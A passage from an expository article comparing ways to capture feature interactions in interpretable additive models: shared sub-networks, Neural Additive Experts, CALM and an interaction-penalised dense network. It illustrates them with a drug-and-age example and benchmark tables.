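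A shared sub-network for dose and age gets the effect right. It adds 1.0 to the score of a 75-year-old who takes 2 units and subtracts 1.0 from the score of a 50-year-old on the same dose. A heatmap of the two features shows that the effect reverses at age 65. If the group had more features, one heatmap could not show the whole effect.

*Generalizing Neural Additive Models via Statistical Multimodal Analysis* (Kim, Di Martino and Sapiro, 2024) treats such reversals as a problem of hidden subpopulations. If the hospital had not recorded age, patients on the same dose would have two typical outcomes, and a single curve would run between them. The paper's mixture of neural additive models learns several relationships between the features and the outcome and assigns each a probability. An earlier abstract of the same title calls these "multiple fixed relationships", whereas an ordinary NAM learns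 only one. For the drug, the mixture could produce a falling line and a rising line, each with a probability of 0.5, so a doctor would at least see that the effect varies.

### Several networks per feature and a gate

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, object that such a mixture applies the same weights to every feature, so one feature's effect cannot switch without the others. Their own model chooses separately for each feature:

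1. An encoder network turns the feature's value into a list of numbers.
2. Several small networks, called experts, each turn that list into a possible contribution. The main experiments use four experts per feature.
3. A gate gives every expert a score. All the features of the case add to this score.
4. A softmax function converts the scores of a feature's experts into positive weights that add up to 1.
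5. The feature's contribution is the weighted average of its experts' outputs, and the model adds up the contributions as usual.

In symbols,

F(x) = b + Σᵢ oᵢ, where oᵢ = Σₖ rᵢₖ(x) × gᵢₖ(xᵢ)

Each expert gᵢₖ depends only on its own feature, but its weight rᵢₖ depends on all the features. For the drug, one expert might add 1 per unit and another subtract 1 per unit. If the gate gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25 for a 75-year-old, 2 units contribute 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = +1.0. If the weights are reversed for a 50-year-old, 2 units contribute −1.0.

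The main theorem uses the same method. Any continuous function of two features can be approximated by a sum of products, u(x₁) × v(x₂). Two opposite experts supply u, and the gate supplies v by shifting weight between them. Xiong and colleagues conclude that their model can approximate any additive model with pairwise terms as closely as desired. But the theorem allows as many experts as necessary. Under its construction, four experts can represent only a feature's own curve and one product, so only experiments can show how well a model with four experts per feature performs.

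A penalty pulls the model towards plain additivity. It equals λ times the average squared distance between each expert's output and the mean output of that feature's experts. When λ is large, a feature's experts produce nearly the same output, so the gate's choice among them has little effect.

A small penalty also makes the plots more informative. Because a contribution is a weighted average, it lies between the lowest and highest expert outputs for that feature value. Xiong and colleagues plot these bounds, which hold even for combinations of features that never occurred in training. In the drug example, the bounds at 2 units are −2 and +2, a range twice as wide as that of the actual contributions. Experts with slopes of +0.5 and −0.5 per unit, with a gate that puts nearly all the weight on one of them, would make almost the same predictions with bounds of −1 and +1. They would also lower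 the penalty, because the squared distance at 2 units would fall from 4 to 1.

Results on the California housing data fit this account. Additivity here is the share of the variance in a feature's contribution that the feature's own value explains, averaged over features. Tightness is the range of actual contributions divided by the distance between the bounds.

| λ | Additivity | Tightness | RMSE |
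|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.860 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.953 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.988 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.999 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

Raising λ to 0.1 made the bounds much tighter without reducing accuracy. At λ = 10 the model was nearly additive, but its error was 14% higher. Xiong and colleagues state as a theorem that additivity never falls as λ rises, but their proof covers only the disagreement between experts and the limit of very large λ.

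The main comparison uses λ = 0.1 throughout:

| Model | California Housing, RMSE | Song year, mean squared error | MIMIC-II, AUC | MIMIC-III, AUC | Income, AUC | Card fraud, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | 0.572 | 85.25 | 0.834 | 0.813 | 0.910 | 0.977 |
| EBM, no pairs | 0.559 | 85.81 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.927 | 0.974 |
| NAM with pairs | 0.492 | 79.80 | 0.843 | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.985 |
| Neural Additive Experts | 0.451 | 78.66 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.927 | 0.982 |
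| XGBoost | 0.443 | 78.53 | 0.844 | 0.819 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

On the two datasets with numerical outcomes, the gated model nearly matched XGBoost and beat the NAM with pairs. The yes/no tasks left little room for improvement, and the differences on MIMIC-II and card fraud are within the variation between test splits. The gain comes from letting each feature's gate use the other features as input. When Xiong and colleagues restricted each gate to its own feature, the housing error rose to 0.553, about the level of an ordinary additive model. The gated model also trains faster than a model that fits every pair. With 128 features, training took 43 seconds, compared with 1,146 for the NAM with pairs.

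The interaction is now in the gate, which is hard to interpret. In the housing model, the bounds for longitude are far apart between 120° and 119° west. This shows that a district's contribution there depends heavily on its other features, but the plot doesn't show which ones. Xiong and colleagues therefore draw a heatmap of longitude and latitude, leaving the other features out of the gate. It shows higher contributions near the coast. But the softmax combines all the scores, so leaving some out changes the weights, and the heatmap is not a term of the model.

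The gate could be plotted exactly, because every feature adds its own part to every expert's score. With eight features and four experts per feature, that would take 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 curves. Xiong and colleagues count one plot per feature when they compare their model's complexity with pairwise models. Those plots show each feature's range of effects, but not why a particular case received its contribution.

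### A separate curve for each region

A rule such as "age 65 or over" is easier to read than a set of weights. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) builds a model from such rules, the conditionally additive local model (CALM):

F(x) = b + Σᵢ fᵢ^(r)(xᵢ), where r = rᵢ(the other features)

Each feature can have several curves, and its own small decision tree over the other features selects which one applies. A tree of depth one splits once and gives the feature two curves, while the default depth of two allows up to four. Because the trees are separate, the drug's tree can split on age while blood pressure keeps a single curve. If each of ten features had four curves, they would combine into more than a million additive models, but the reader would have only 40 curves to look at.

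Training uses a black box to find the regions and then discards it:

1. Train an accurate reference model, by default XGBoost.
2. For each feature, vary its value in many cases while holding the rest of the case fixed, and record how the reference model's output changes. If the feature does not interact, these response curves have the same shape in every case.
3. Look for the split that most reduces the spread between the response curves. Only features whose spread is at or above the median get a tree, and each split must reduce the spread by more than 5%.
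4. Add the trees one at a time, keeping a tree only if it explains at least one more percentage point of the variance in the reference model's output.
5. Fit the final curves to the real outcomes, each on the cases in its own region.

For the drug, half of the response curves rise and half fall. Splitting at age 65 makes the curves within each group identical, so the spread drops to zero. The age curves also vary with dose, so age gets a candidate tree too. That tree would describe the same interaction, and step 4 discards whichever tree is redundant.

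The drug's plot has two labelled lines, one falling and one rising. A 75-year-old on 2 units gets +1.0 from the line for patients aged 65 and over. The plot for age has a dotted vertical line at 65 because the drug's curve switches at that age. Without the dotted line, a reader could wrongly conclude from the flat age curve that turning 65 does not affect the score. The switch adds nothing to the score for someone who does not take the drug and adds 2 for someone on 2 units. An upward arrow marks a jump that never lowers the score.

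In a model of bike rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and one for days off. At 8 am, the hour contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. Moving from 8 am to 10 am on a working day lowers the prediction by exactly 353 rentals, whatever the weather. In a pairwise model of the same data, the same move mostly changes the prediction by between −430 and −257, depending on the values of the features that share a heatmap with the hour.

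Regions suit some interactions better than others. In an artificial example where the signs of two features determined the curve of a third, CALM had an R² of 0.990 and a pairwise model only 0.711, because a sum of pairwise terms cannot express an interaction among three features. When the effect of one feature changed gradually with another, CALM had to approximate the slope with a few steps and did slightly worse than the pairwise model, at 0.958 against 0.972. If the drug became steadily more harmful with age, the labels would therefore suggest sudden changes at ages where the harm does not jump.

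*Interpretability-by-Design* tests CALM on 14 datasets with numerical outcomes and 10 with yes/no outcomes. The five below, all with numerical outcomes, show how much the gain varies. Errors are RMSE, and the last two columns count what each model adds beyond one curve per feature.

| Dataset | EBM, no pairs | CALM | EBM, pairs | XGBoost | Curves added by CALM | Heatmaps added by EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
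| Bike Sharing | 100.2 | 62.4 | 54.8 | 39.4 | 5.4 | 10 |
| California Housing | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 4.2 | 8 |
| Aerofoil noise | 4.54 | 3.05 | 2.05 | 1.54 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Parkinson's motor score | 4.11 | 2.12 | 2.57 | 1.44 | 15.4 | 18 |
| Appliance energy | 83.8 | 82.9 | 76.1 | 68.0 | 34.6 | 26 |

CALM was clearly better than the EBM without pairs on 11 of the 24 datasets and never clearly worse. Against the EBM with pairs, it won once, lost 11 times and drew on the rest. Its accuracy is therefore "broadly comparable" to that of pairwise models mainly for yes/no outcomes, where it drew on seven of ten datasets. For numerical outcomes, it lost on eight of 14. Where XGBoost beat the EBM without pairs, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap. Deeper trees closed more of it, but each extra level roughly doubled the number of interactions a reader had to follow.

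The rules are fairly stable but not fixed. Across five fits on overlapping parts of the data, 71% of the features kept exactly the same tree structure, counting features with no tree as stable. If kidney function declines with age, the drug's two lines might be labeled by "poor kidney function" instead of "65 or over". The predictions would be nearly the same, but a doctor would interpret the drug's effect differently.

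In a small experiment, 25 people answered questions about how the hour affects bike rentals, once with CALM's labelled curves and once with the main curve and heatmaps of a pairwise model. They got 54% of the answers right with CALM and 34% with the pairwise model. Among the 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, the figures were 65% and 31%. The study did not vary the order of the two conditions, so practice may explain part of the difference, and it covered only one feature of one dataset. Labelled curves seem easier to read than heatmaps, but people still got almost half of the answers wrong with them.

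### Measuring the interaction in an ordinary network

Di Cecco penalises an ordinary dense network for its interactions. The penalty, called the quadrilateral loss, compares two cases x and z before and after they exchange the value of one feature i:

Qᵢ = F(x) − F(x with zᵢ) − F(z with xᵢ) + F(z)

Q is a mixed difference between one feature and all the others taken together. Suppose a 75-year-old on 2 units and a 50-year-old on none exchange doses. The 75-year-old's score falls from 1 to 0 and the 50-year-old's falls from 0 to −1, so Q = 1 − 0 − (−1) + 0 = 2.

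If Q is zero for every feature and every pair of cases, the model must be additive. If we replace a patient's features one at a time with those of a fixed reference patient, each replacement changes the score by an amount that depends only on that feature, because Q is zero. The score is therefore a constant plus one such amount per feature. The penalty uses differences between whole cases because mixed derivatives fail to detect interactions in ReLU networks. These networks are piecewise linear, and their interactions lie at the boundaries between the linear pieces, so a mixed derivative at a typical point misses them.

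Training adds λ times the average of Q² to the error, computing that average at each step from pairs of training cases and a few random features. On the California housing data, with a small network and λ = 0.1, the average Q² fell by 91% while the mean squared error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. Di Cecco concludes that most of the interactions a network learns are redundant.

That conclusion needs some care, because exchanging features can create impossible cases. A district with the longitude of San Francisco and the latitude of Los Angeles would lie in the Pacific Ocean. Some of the interaction that the penalty removes may concern places with no houses, so losing it would not reduce accuracy. The interaction that remains can also improve accuracy considerably. With a larger network and λ = 1, only 1.6% of the original Q² was left, but the error was 0.328, compared with 0.388 for an ordinary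 NAM and 0.282 for the unpenalised network.

The penalty can improve accuracy when data are scarce. On 1,599 red wines, values of λ between 0.3 and 3 lowered the error in all ten repetitions. For predicting heart disease among 303 patients, the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.895 to 0.924, but a NAM reached 0.923, so there was no reason to keep any interactions. The method also fails clearly in some cases, such as predicting the strength of concrete, where its mean squared error was 70.4, against 32.3 for an additive model built from one-split trees.

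Q can be tracked separately for each feature during training. On the housing data, latitude and longitude began with the largest interactions and lost more than 99.9% of them, while average occupancy went from the smallest to the largest. Over 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between the initial and remaining interactions averaged only 0.25. A modeller who picks the strongest interactions in an unpenalised network may therefore keep different ones from those a penalised network would retain.

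The penalised network has no separate terms to plot, so Di Cecco draws a feature's curve by varying that feature while holding the others at their averages. In an unpenalised network, the curve depends on the values chosen for the others. For example, the drug's line would slope downwards if the average patient were 60 and upwards if the average patient were 70. As Q approaches zero, the curve depends less on those values and becomes a true shape function. If a drug's effect reverses with age, the reader must choose between a flat curve with a low Q, which hides the reversal, and an unreliable curve with a high Q, which indicates an interaction but does not identify the other feature.

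This is also why Di Cecco advises against tuning λ for accuracy alone. On the housing data, doing so led to a λ of about 0.06, which restored most of the interactions that the penalty was supposed to remove.

### Looking for the reversal

For the 75-year-old on 2 units, the four designs give a reader the following:

| Design | What the model reports | Where the reversal is | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
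| Shared sub-network | dose and age together: +1.0 | in the group's function | one heatmap, or many slices if the group is larger |
| Neural Additive Experts | dose: +1.0, within a range of possible effects | in the gate's weights | an extra heatmap that only approximates the model |
| CALM | dose: +1.0, from the line for 65 and over | in a rule about age | two labelled lines |
| Penalised dense network | an approximate curve and the amount of interaction left | in the network's weights | further analysis of the network |

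A shared sub-network does not give a separate contribution for each of its members. The two models that report +1.0 for the dose do, and they add exactly that amount to the prediction, but the data are equally consistent with assigning the effect to age. A gated model could instead give age two opposite experts and let the dose set their weights, and CALM could give age a separate curve for each dose. Either version would make the same predictions and report 0 for the drug and +1.0 for age. Training determines which version a doctor sees, just as a convention determines how Shapley values divide a joint effect. A heatmap shows the joint effect without assigning it to either feature.

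With that reservation, a short set of regions is easier to inspect than a feature group. A doctor can check "from 65 onwards, the drug raises the risk" against medical knowledge and correct one line without changing the other. The advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows, and the 35 extra curves for appliance energy would be no easier to check than a few heatmaps.

For one known pair of features, a shared sub-network is clearer than a gate, because a single heatmap is easier to inspect. A gate has an advantage over a group of six features, because it still gives the reader a guaranteed range for each feature and shows which effects vary most. The gate also predicted better than regions on California Housing, the one dataset that allows a comparison. Neural Additive Experts, which uses a gate, closed about 93% of the gap between the EBM without pairs and XGBoost, while CALM, which uses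 regions, closed roughly 30%, in separate experiments with similar baselines.
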